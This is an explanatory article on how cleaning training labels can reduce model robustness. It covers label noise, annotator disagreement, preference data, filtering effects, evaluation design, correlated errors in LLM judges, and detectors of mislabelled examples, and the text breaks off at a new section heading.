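# When cleaning training data makes a model less robust

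## Noise, disagreement and what cleaning removes

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people, called annotators, have labelled, rated or compared, and those judgements contain mistakes. Data cleaning means looking for the mistakes before training and removing or repairing them. Teams delete labels that look wrong, drop annotators who often disagree with the others, merge several answers into one, and remove repeated examples. Cleaning often makes a model more accurate, but it can also make the model worse in use, because a label that looks wrong may record a rare case or a minority view, and both will come up after release.

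Suppose a company is training a filter for abusive messages and asks ten annotators to label one message. Seven call it harmful and three do not, but the training file holds only one label per message. If the team records the majority vote, "harmful", the message looks the same as one that all ten called harmful. Recording the share, 0.7, keeps the split but not which annotators were on each side. The team could also discard the message as too contentious, or discard the three annotators if they often dissent on other messages. The majority vote also depends on which annotators are chosen. If 70% of the public would call the message harmful, a random panel of three would still vote "not harmful" about 22% of the time.

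### Label noise

Perhaps the three simply got it wrong. Label noise means labels that differ from the right answer on a task that has one. Write y for the right label and ỹ for the recorded one. A transition matrix T then describes the noise: its entry T_ij is the probability that an item whose right label is i ends up with label j. An invented two-class example:

| | Recorded as harmful | Recorded as harmless |
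|---|---|---|
| Right label: harmful | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Right label: harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Here annotators miss 30% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones.

In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) sort label noise by what the flips depend on. Under random (or symmetric) noise, every label flips with the same probability ε, so the rows of a two-class matrix are (1 − ε, ε) and (ε, 1 − ε). With K classes, each wrong class has probability ε/(K − 1). Under class-dependent noise, flip probabilities differ between classes, as in the table. For example, people mistake a dog for a cat more often than for a fish. Under item-dependent noise, the matrix varies with the item x. For example, annotators might label a plain threat correctly 99 times in 100 but a sarcastic remark only 60 times in 100.

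Even when labels are flipped at random, a rare class ends up with a larger share of wrong labels than a common one. If 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful and each label is flipped with probability 0.1, then on average 90 harmful messages keep their label and 90 harmless ones are mislabeled as harmful. Half of the "harmful" labels are then wrong, compared with about 1% of the "harmless" labels. A cleaning rule that cannot distinguish the truly harmful messages from the mislabeled ones will remove some of each.

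The mistakes people make when labeling images depend on the individual image as well as its class. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online annotators to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with three annotators per image. Individual labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and majority voting cut that to 9%. The researchers then split each class into five clusters of similar pictures. If errors depended only on class, every cluster within a class would show the same confusions, and a statistical test firmly rejected that. They also trained an ordinary network on a deliberately bad version of the human labels, which kept a wrong answer wherever any of the three annotators had given one. It reached 78% test accuracy, 9 points lower than with artificial noise that confused the classes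 at the same average rates.

Wei and colleagues also relabelled CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Some of its photographs show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but many annotators chose "man". Their answers count as errors, although both labels are correct.

### Why annotators differ

So a label can differ from the official answer without being a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates the causes of these differences with a statistical model adapted from survey research. It illustrates them with short remarks that two annotators judge offensive or not on two occasions.

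An annotator who finds "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" inoffensive may mark it offensive by mistake through inattention, and would correct the label on a second look. "Oh, that's just perfect" is ambiguous, because nobody can tell without context whether it is praise or sarcasm. Two annotators disagree about "You're being ridiculous" because their values differ. One labels it offensive both times, the other never does, and each stands by the answer. A person may also contradict their own earlier label, but this is more a symptom than a cause, because a lapse, an ambiguous item or a change of mind can each produce it.

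The right remedy for annotator disagreement depends on its cause. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. Retraining or dropping annotators helps when they have ignored the instructions. It does not help when the instructions are vague and need rewriting, or when the item lacks the needed information and has to be reprocessed or removed. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated widespread low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, which does not make an ambiguous task any clearer.

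The labels for a single item often include both errors and legitimate variation. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither, and to write a reason for every label. A month or more later, the annotators judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They rejected about 11% of their own. Removing the labels that none of the annotators who gave them still supported cut the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Errors therefore accounted for about a third of the labels beyond the first on each item, and the rest remained. The items came from a pool selected for disagreement, so ordinary data would probably contain less error and less variation.

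Chew and colleagues reanalysed these annotations under two definitions of error. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label compared with clear items when labels were checked against the consensus answer, but somewhat lower odds when they were checked against what each annotator later stood by. The first figure is partly circular, because items were flagged as ambiguous based on the pattern of annotations. Still, the reversal is a problem for any filter that treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of error.

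In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), sixteen annotators labelled 50 contested items in each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They matched their own earlier answers 74.2% of the time and one another's 66.7% of the time. On such items, much of the apparent disagreement between people is no larger than one person's inconsistency over time. The researchers had hoped to use the two figures to sort items. If annotators differed from one another but each stayed consistent, that would suggest the item was subjective, while inconsistent individual answers would suggest it was ambiguous. They tried to validate this against expert opinions on which items were subjective or ambiguous, but those opinions did not track the agreement figures, and on some tasks the experts hardly agreed with one another.

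When annotators contradict their own earlier labels, the contradictions may even follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, in sessions months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but labeled the segments differently, using nearly the same sequence of roles shifted by one step. One reader is weak evidence, but random lapses would not produce that kind of shift.

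### From noise to information

Researchers long treated all of this as one problem with one solution. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates a single true label for each item and each annotator's error rates. Majority voting also assumes that each item has one true label. In the late 2000s several researchers proposed removing items on which annotators disagreed, but others had begun to doubt that every item has a single true label. By 2015 Aroyo and Welty were arguing that an item can have a range of reasonable interpretations. In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected about 50 judgements on each of nearly 500 sentence pairs and found plausible variation in at least a fifth of their data.

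Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the idea its current name. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. The paper divides the field into those who resolve variation by aggregating or filtering and those who embrace it. The second group trains on the separate answers or on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who gave each answer. Plank cites evidence against filtering that training only on high-agreement items can lower performance.

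Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, go further and ask developers to preserve variation as an end in itself, because it reflects the plurality of human values. This is a moral claim, so accuracy figures cannot settle it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the value of disagreement depends on the task. If annotators disagree about how often a name occurs in a document, the disagreement is noise, because there is only one right answer. Judging whether a remark is sexist draws on their own beliefs, so disagreement is worth keeping, although careless answers will be mixed in with it. They repeat a cautionary example of researchers who pursued agreement so hard that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label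 Variation* (2025) also does not class observed variation as noise or signal in advance. This more selective position seems the best supported, given how thoroughly noise and signal mix in the data of Weber-Genzel and colleagues.

### The operations, and what they may damage

Five operations recur in practice, and each leaves something different behind of the seven-to-three message.

| Operation | What the team does | What remains of the message |
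|---|---|---|
| Delete | Takes out an item, a single label, or all of one annotator's work | Nothing, or only the seven "harmful" labels |
| Correct | Replaces labels that look wrong | Ten "harmful" labels |
| Down-weight | Keeps the example but lets it count for less in training | The same labels, with less influence |
| Aggregate | Merges the ten answers into one | "Harmful", or the soft label 0.7 |
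| Deduplicate | Removes or down-weights repeated or nearly repeated examples | One copy, even if users posted it 400 times |

Filtering deletes examples according to a rule. Song and colleagues note that the older filtering methods suffer from "over-cleaning", meaning they also remove many correctly labelled examples.

Whether such losses matter depends on what the model has to withstand. Robustness is how well performance holds up, and the word has four senses that are easy to confuse. A model may be robust to unusual inputs, such as rare slang. It may serve under-represented groups as well as it serves the majority. It may keep working when the data shift, say from one website to another. Or it may resist deliberate attacks, including inputs built to fool it and labels flipped to corrupt its training. One cleaning step can improve robustness in one sense and reduce it in another. For example,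 a filter that catches maliciously flipped labels may also discard most messages in a minority dialect.

Calibration is a separate property: how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Plank points out that measuring it against the majority answer is misleading where people genuinely disagree. If 70% of people find each message in a large set harmful, the majority label is "harmful" every time. A model that reports 70% then looks underconfident, even though that is exactly the share of people who find each message harmful.

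### Preference pairs

Much of the human judgement that shapes language models comes as preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one an annotator preferred. Developers usually interpret them through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score and makes the choice depend on the difference:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

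Here x is the prompt, A and B are the responses, A ≻ B means that the annotator prefers A, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A, a gap of 0.85 in A's favor gives about 70%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%, so the share of contradictory comparisons indicates how strong a preference is.

A reward model is a network that learns r from the recorded pairs. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, training minimises the loss

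L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the other one, and E is the average over the dataset. The loss is small when the model scores the preferred response well above its rival. Developers then tune the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from its starting point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the ideal result of that tuning satisfies r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Here π(y | x) is the probability that the tuned model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same for the starting model, and β sets how strongly the tuning holds the two together. The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to that prompt. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, written π_θ,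 where θ stands for its adjustable parameters:

L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])]

The pairs that change the model most in training are those it currently ranks opposite to their labels. These include both mislabelled pairs and pairs that accurately record an unusual taste.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that one set of scores fits everybody. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways people break this assumption. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. They may also have different tastes, and pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of tastes.

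### What filtering does to the data

Let P(x, y) be the distribution of inputs and labels that a team has collected. After filtering, the model learns from

P(x, y | kept) = P(x, y) · P(kept | x, y) / P(kept)

If a filter is equally likely to keep every example, it changes only the size of the dataset. Otherwise it also reweights the data, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are in a dialect that few annotators speak, and a filter keeps half of those and 95% of the others. The dialect's share falls from 10% to 5.5%.

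Filtered data should be compared with the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs and people that the model encounters in use. The filtered data can be split into two factors, P(x | kept) and P(y | x, kept). Removing mistakes improves the second, because the labels on a given kind of message become closer to the ones that will be right in use. Removing whole kinds of message makes the first a worse match for deployment if users will keep sending them, and one filter can have both effects. Down-weighting and deduplication follow the same formula, with a weight in place of the probability of being kept. Correction and aggregation change only the labels. For messages like the one at the start, a majority vote of a large panel turns a 70% chance of "harmful" into certainty.

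The original release of HelpSteer2, a public set of preference data, held about 10,000 pairs and left out those with high disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the full 12,000 and found that annotators' preferences diverged on 24% of them. In a sample of these divergences that they checked by hand, errors in the responses played a part in 24% and differing tastes in length in 44%. The model's users will also differ in whether they prefer short or long answers.

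## Choosing a test that can reveal harm from cleaning

If a team cleans its whole collection and only then splits it into training and test data, the test set loses the same kinds of example as the training set. The accuracy that users get is

P(correct) = P(kept) · P(correct | kept) + P(removed) · P(correct | removed)

where "kept" and "removed" stand for what the filter would do with an incoming item. A filtered test measures only P(correct | kept). Suppose the filter would remove 8% of messages, mostly in a minority dialect. Training without them cuts accuracy on such messages from 70% to 50% and raises it on the rest from 90% to 91%. Users see accuracy fall from 88.4% to 87.7%, while the filtered test shows a gain of one point.

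Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, object to dropping disputed items in work on hate speech and sentiment. Doing so can raise test accuracy, but similar items still appear after release, and users still hold the views that the filter removed.

The team has to create the test set and set it aside before anyone writes a filtering rule. To create it, the team samples items from the traffic it expects, collects several annotations per item, and marks the contested items. The validation set, which the team uses to choose training settings, also has to be set aside before filtering. Otherwise the team will pick settings that suit the filtered data.

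### Errors in standard test sets

An uncleaned test set also contains label errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for them in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. For each item, they took class probabilities from a model that had not trained on it, and flagged the item if its recorded label looked implausible compared with the label the model predicted. Five annotators then checked each flagged item, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with it. This check confirmed 51% of the flags on average, so deleting every flagged item would have removed about as many correct labels as incorrect ones.

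The ten test sets had at least 3.3% errors on average. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the annotators confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or 6%. Experts then found that about 16% of a sample of unflagged images were also mislabelled, which would put the total nearer 20%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two later relabelings of the same images, which give error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. The two relabelings differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of images.

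Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 models on ImageNet as a whole, but nearly reversed it on the mislabelled images alone. NASNet, a large network, fell from 1st to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes. The result may also reflect how the corrections were made, since a ResNet-50 model proposed them and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 took the top two places. The corrected test is also filtered, because it leaves out 1,488 of the 2,916 images, where the annotators did not settle on the proposed replacement as the single right label.

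Correcting the labels can also change which system scores higher on a full test. Word sense disambiguation is the task of picking which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers from each system against three successive versions of the labels. The language model GPT-5.5 went from 85.4% to 91.8% and then 95.6%. SANDWiCH, a specialised system, went from 86.6% to 86.1% and then 85.2%, so it started about one point ahead of GPT-5.5 and ended about ten points behind.

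An uncorrected test can also understate the benefit of cleaning. Philippov and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to relabel a training set of 226,036 word uses, which changed 21% of the labels, and then retrained three older systems without altering anything else. The systems gained 2.4 to 3.4 points on the original human test labels, but 5.3 to 6.2 points on test labels that other researchers had already corrected by hand. A model trained on uncorrected data learns the annotators' habitual mistakes, and an uncorrected test counts those mistakes as correct.

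Building a harder test from items that models get wrong collects bad labels. Guo took the 1,892 ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard item such a test needs. This method also collects questions that annotators disagree on. In VQA v2, where ten people answered each question about a picture, fewer than half of them agreed with the official answer on 19% of questions. Among the questions that six models all failed, the figure was 66%. A team should therefore define its contested items by the annotators' answers, and have people check the labels.

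Even many bad labels may have little effect on how models compare. For 32% of the ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a published test built from model failures, none of the accepted labels is correct. When Guo scored models on the classes that people had found in these pictures, leaving out pictures with none, the best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the top ten shifted by at most two places. Bad labels are most dangerous when they favour one of the models being compared, which is likely when one was trained with cleaning and the other without.

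In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined seven benchmarks using the answers of 114 models, and traced some errors to older datasets that the builders had copied from. They also found items with no single defensible answer. They argue that such items may be usable in training, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test items because each label is treated as the truth. That is right for a test with one answer per item, but leaving these items out brings back the original problem, because the test can't show whether cleaning made a model worse at handling them. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) called the drive to minimise disagreement and fix datasets a "gross oversimplification", and proposed including disagreement in the scoring.

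### Disagreement deconvolution

Gordon and colleagues developed a method that separates lasting differences of opinion among annotators from inconsistency in each annotator's own answers. An annotator's primary label is the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers. The model's score depends on how often it matches annotators' primary labels. The calculation has four steps.

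1. Estimate p_flip, the chance that a recorded label is not the annotator's primary one. In a yes-or-no task, people contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is a flip. The rate of self-contradiction is therefore r = 2p_flip(1 − p_flip), which gives p_flip = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. Few annotators see the same item twice, so the researchers pool items with similar levels of disagreement. For one such group of comments r was 0.291, and p_flip comes to about 0.18.
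2. Take the flips out of the observed shares. If a share p of annotators chose a label and there are K possible labels, the adjusted share is max(p − p_flip/(K − 1), 0) / (1 − K·p_flip/(K − 1)). Suppose six of ten annotators in that group called a comment toxic. The adjusted share is (0.6 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.36), or roughly 65%.
3. Draw at least ten labels for each item from the adjusted shares.
4. Compare the model's one answer with every drawn label, using any ordinary measure.

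Where nobody labelled an item twice, the researchers predict each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators and use the error rate as p_flip.

They applied this to an "oracle" that always gives the majority answer and so scores perfectly on a conventional test. ROC AUC, in the first row below, is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, counting ties as half.

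| Task | Measure | Oracle against all recorded labels | Oracle after deconvolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Word senses | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

A real toxicity classifier fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

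These figures depend a good deal on how one estimates p_flip. With the second method, the toxicity oracle scores 0.806 instead of 0.734. Gordon and colleagues also checked the method on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, so those annotators' usual answers were known. The method closed 27% of the gap in accuracy between a test of single labels and a test of usual answers, and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC. Repeated labelling detects only inconsistency, so it can't distinguish an annotator who misreads the instructions the same way every time from one with a settled view.

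Even after this adjustment, accuracy doesn't measure whether a model has learned how divided people are. Take again a message that 70% of people find harmful. A model that reports a 70% chance of harm and one that reports 99% both answer "harmful", so both agree with 70% of people. A filter could therefore destroy the information about the split without changing accuracy. Squared error would change, since it averages 0.21 for the first model and 0.29 for the second. Gordon and colleagues prefer to score the decision, since a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, but a team worried about cleaning needs both measures.

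### What an overall score can hide

Suppose a filter raises accuracy by 1 point on clear items and lowers it by 6 points on contested ones. If a share q of the items is contested, overall accuracy changes by (1 − q) · 1 − q · 6 points.

| Contested share of the test | Measured change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | +1.0 |
| 5% | +0.65 |
| 10% | +0.3 |
| 14.3% | 0 |
| 20% | −0.4 |
| 30% | −1.1 |

If cleaning raises the score by 1 point on clear items and lowers it by 6 points on contested ones, the overall score rises by 0.3 points when 10% of traffic is contested. The gain and loss cancel when the contested share is one in seven. For a gain of g on clear items and a loss of l on contested ones, this break-even share is g/(g + l). If the same filter is also applied to the test set, it removes contested items there too, and the team measures a larger gain than users will get.

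If 10% of messages are contested, a team might reasonably decide to use the filter. But if those messages come mainly from one group of users, that group gets much worse service in exchange for a gain that nobody else will notice. The share of contested messages can also change, for example when a political event fills the platform with arguments. It is safer to report clear and contested items separately, then calculate the total for several plausible shares.

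Cleaning can also help a model on unusual cases and hurt it on common ones. In Philippov and colleagues' relabelling experiment, the retrained systems gained 12 to 18 points where the right meaning was not the word's most common one, and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points where it was. The original labels had overused common meanings, and correcting them helped the systems with rarer ones.

### A comparison with four arms

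If a model trained on filtered data performs differently from one trained on all the data, the cause is unclear because filtering changes both the amount of data and its composition. Training two more models helps separate these effects. One is trained after deleting the same number of examples at random. The other is trained with the flagged examples kept, but with their labels corrected or their weight reduced.

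| Contrast | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Filtered against all data | The total effect of the filter |
| Random deletion against all data | The cost of having fewer examples |
| Filtered against random deletion | The effect of which examples the filter chose |
| Corrected or down-weighted against filtered | What the flagged items are worth if the team keeps them |

Suppose accuracy on contested items is 60% with all data, 59% after random deletion and 54% after filtering. One of the six lost points comes from the smaller dataset and five from the filter's choices. If down-weighting examples instead of removing them gives 59%, most of the loss was avoidable. If the filtered model instead beat random deletion but trailed the model trained on all the data, the filter would have removed examples that were less useful than average but still useful.

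Correction and down-weighting are worth testing in separate arms if the budget allows. If correction helps much more, the items were probably useful but mislabeled.

All arms should start from the same model and get the same number of training steps and tuning effort. If the filter removes more of one class than another, a second random arm that deletes as many examples from each class as the filter did will show how much of the effect comes from class balance. The team also needs several training runs per arm, with a new random deletion each time, since two runs on identical data can differ by a point or more.

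The word-sense experiment has two of these arms, all data and corrected data. It gives good evidence that correction helped, but it didn't test whether deleting the disputed fifth of the labels would have worked as well.

### How many contested items the test needs

For two models that answer separate samples of items, the number needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

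where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A fall from 60% to 57% takes about 4,200 contested items per arm. A fall to 54% takes about 1,060. If a tenth of traffic is contested, a plain random sample would have to contain 42,000 items to include 4,200 contested ones, so it makes sense to oversample them and reweight afterwards.

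Fewer items are usually needed when both models answer the same ones, because only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference between them. If the filtered model loses 9% of the items and gains another 6%, about 1,300 items are enough to detect the net fall of 3 points. Philippov and colleagues compare models this way, but they have only 307 hard items, on which GPT-5.5 scores 66.1%, with a 95% interval from 60.9% to 71.3%. A three-point fall could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

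Wrong test labels increase the number of items needed. If 10% of the labels in a two-class test are flipped at random, a true fall of 3 points appears as a fall of 2.4, and the unpaired comparison needs about 6,700 items per arm. Drawing ten labels per item, as in disagreement deconvolution, does not make the sample ten times larger, because all ten depend on the same message and the same model answer.

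### When similar models clean and judge

Collecting several human annotations for each of thousands of contested items is expensive, so a team may prefer to have a language model judge them. If a similar model cleaned the training data, the test can fail badly at revealing harm from the cleaning.

Suppose the cleaning model mislabels a certain kind of sarcasm as abuse. The new model learns the mistake and goes from right to wrong on 6% of contested items. If the judge never makes that mistake, the measured score on contested items falls by 6 points. If the judge makes it on half of the affected items, the score doesn't change, because the false gains on that half cancel the losses on the other half. If the judge makes it on 70% of them, the score rises by 2.4 points.

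Language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. (The relevant overlap in the sarcasm example would be lower, since the judge may not err at all.) More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company as that model.

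Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that all nine of their judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama 51%.

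The bias can also pass through training data, which is closer to what happens in cleaning. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had different language models write training data for copies of the same small model and then judge the results. Their bias score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student, the copy trained on its data, exceeds the average from the two judges being compared. The score reached 37% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 on one benchmark, but stayed near zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They count a judge as related to the model that wrote the data if the two are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family.

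*PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing models that evaluate AI agents, provides some contrary evidence, as it found no systematic self-preference. One evaluator was 9.1 points more accurate on its own runs, another was 0.6 points less accurate and a third was 15.7 points less accurate. These gaps mostly followed the difficulty of the runs. However, this check covers only the models that generated the runs. It cannot isolate the influence of the judge that filtered the dataset, because that judge helped determine which items are in it.

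Human review does not remove the problem entirely if a model selects what people review. In the word-sense study, three lexicographers made the final corrections without knowing the old labels or which model had selected what. But they saw only 363 items, all of which had labels that variants of GPT-5.5 disagreed with. Any wrong label that GPT-5.5 agreed with stayed in the test. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points from these corrections, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5, so bias towards one model is not the main explanation, though errors shared between models could be. The systems retrained on GPT-5.5's labels also gained more on this test (6.8 to 7.9 points) than on the two tests that GPT-5.5 had no part in. Philippov and colleagues sensibly base their argument on those two.

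In Land and Bikel's audit, one reward model agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. They suspect that it was trained on overlapping data or that its developers tuned it to the benchmarks. If such a model were used to filter training data, it could pass the benchmark's errors on to the model trained on that data, which would then score higher on the benchmark for reproducing them.

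Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pairing of judge and model against ground truth. The calibration has to use the same kind of items as the test, because a judge's accuracy can differ between datasets. When Guo asked two frontier models to find wrong labels and counted those that both flagged, they caught 68% of the errors in one set of difficult images, but only one of the 14 that a human annotator had found in another. For a test of cleaning, that means having people who have not seen the cleaning model's output relabel a random sample of the contested items. The team should then estimate the judge's error separately for each of the four arms, because a judge related to the cleaning model may favour the filtered arm.

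## Removing examples that look mislabelled

When a dataset is too large for people to check every label, a team can train a model on it and look for labels that conflict with the model's predictions. Deleting those examples often removes many real errors, but it also tends to remove correctly labelled examples of unusual kinds, because the model predicts those badly too.

### How the main detectors work

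Many detectors start from the loss on an example. For a classifier, this is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The loss is 0.11 when p is 90% and 2.3 when p is 10%.

Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest loss. Neural networks usually learn common patterns first and memorise odd labels later, so mislabelled examples tend to have the highest loss early in training. But a network that picks its own training examples can reinforce its early mistakes. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) therefore trains two networks side by side.

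1. Both networks compute their loss on the same small batch of examples.
2. Each network picks the share R(T) of the batch on which its loss is lowest, where T counts passes through the data.
3. Each network then learns from the examples that the other one picked.

On pass T through the data, the networks train on a share R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1) of each batch. They start with nearly all of it and skip a fraction τ after ten passes. Han and colleagues set τ to the fraction of labels that are wrong, which a team has to know or estimate.

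Confident learning is a method for finding examples that probably belong to a different class from their label. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes several versions. The default works as follows.

1. Split the data into four parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three, so that no model judges examples it has trained on.
2. For each class j, set a threshold t_j equal to the average probability of j among the examples labelled j.
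3. For each example, list the classes whose probability reaches their threshold and take the most probable of them. If it differs from the recorded label, flag the example.
4. Delete the flagged examples and reweight the classes to make up for the deletions.

The thresholds help keep examples from classes that are difficult for the model. Suppose t is 0.95 for "harmless" and 0.55 for "harmful", and the model gives a message labelled "harmful" a 0.80 probability of being harmless. A rule based on the model's top answer would flag the message. Confident learning keeps it because 0.80 is below the threshold for "harmless".

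Area under the margin, from Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, follows each example through training. The margin is the model's raw score for the recorded label minus its highest score for any other label, and the method averages it over T passes:

AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σ_t [z_y^(t)(x) − max_{i≠y} z_i^(t)(x)]

Here z_i^(t)(x) is the score for class i after pass t. If a picture of a bird has the label "dog", training on the other bird pictures keeps raising its score for "bird", so its average margin is low.

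To find a cut-off, Pleiss and colleagues move a random sample of examples into a made-up extra class. The network can learn that class only by memorising, so these examples behave much like mislabelled ones. They then delete any other example whose average margin is no higher than the 99th percentile for the made-up class. A second run uses a different sample, so that the examples relabelled in the first run can be checked too. Both runs stop about halfway through normal training, before the network has memorised much. Unlike co-teaching, the method needs no estimate of the share of wrong labels.

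### Gains from deletion

Deletion helps most when many labels are wrong. When Han and colleagues randomly flipped half of the CIFAR-10 training labels, an ordinary network reached 48.9% accuracy on the test images, compared with 74.0% for co-teaching. When they flipped 20% of the labels, the gap was smaller, with 76.3% for the ordinary network and 82.3% for co-teaching.

In that second setting, co-teaching also did worse than a method that deletes nothing. This method estimates the transition matrix and adjusts the training loss to allow for it. It reached 84.6% on CIFAR-10 and 61.9% on CIFAR-100, where co-teaching reached 54.2%. But when 45% of the labels in each class were flipped to one particular other class, it reached only 6.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.6% for co-teaching.

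A detector can be inaccurate and still help. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, confident learning raised accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%. It caught 86% of the errors, but only 67% of the examples it flagged were errors. In a training set of 50,000, that means deleting about 8,600 wrong labels and 4,200 correct ones. CIFAR-10 has thousands of pictures per class, so losing a tenth of the correctly labelled ones does little harm. Han and colleagues found that skipping more examples than are mislabelled can help on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With half of the labels flipped, skipping 62.5% of each batch gave 98.6% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for skipping 50%. Skipping 75% reduced accuracy to 79.4%.

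Those errors were artificial, but deletion has also worked on real ones. The labels in WebVision come from the search queries that found the pictures. Pleiss and colleagues deleted 17.8% of a 50-class subset, and the test error fell from 21.4% to 19.8%. On Clothing1M, a million pictures of clothes labelled in a similar way, the test error fell from 33.5% to 29.6%.

Removing suspect examples helps less when the data are carefully labelled. On the original CIFAR-100, deleting 13% of the examples cut the error from 33.0% to 31.8%. Deleting examples at random increased the error at every size that Pleiss and colleagues tried, so the choice of examples mattered. Deleting suspect examples from ImageNet took the error from 24.2% to 24.4%. Song, Hu and colleagues (2020) saw the same pattern in *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification*, where they set the cut-off differently,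 by simulating the losses that randomly labelled examples would have. Their method raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88.5% to 94.7% when 20% of the labels were random, and left it about the same (96.3% and 96.2%) when none were.

A worse detector can reduce accuracy on such data. Pleiss and colleagues also tested INCV, which filters by repeated cross-validation. It deleted 27% of CIFAR-100 and raised the error from 33.0% to 38.2%, probably because it removed difficult pictures that were correctly labelled.

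### Correct examples with high loss

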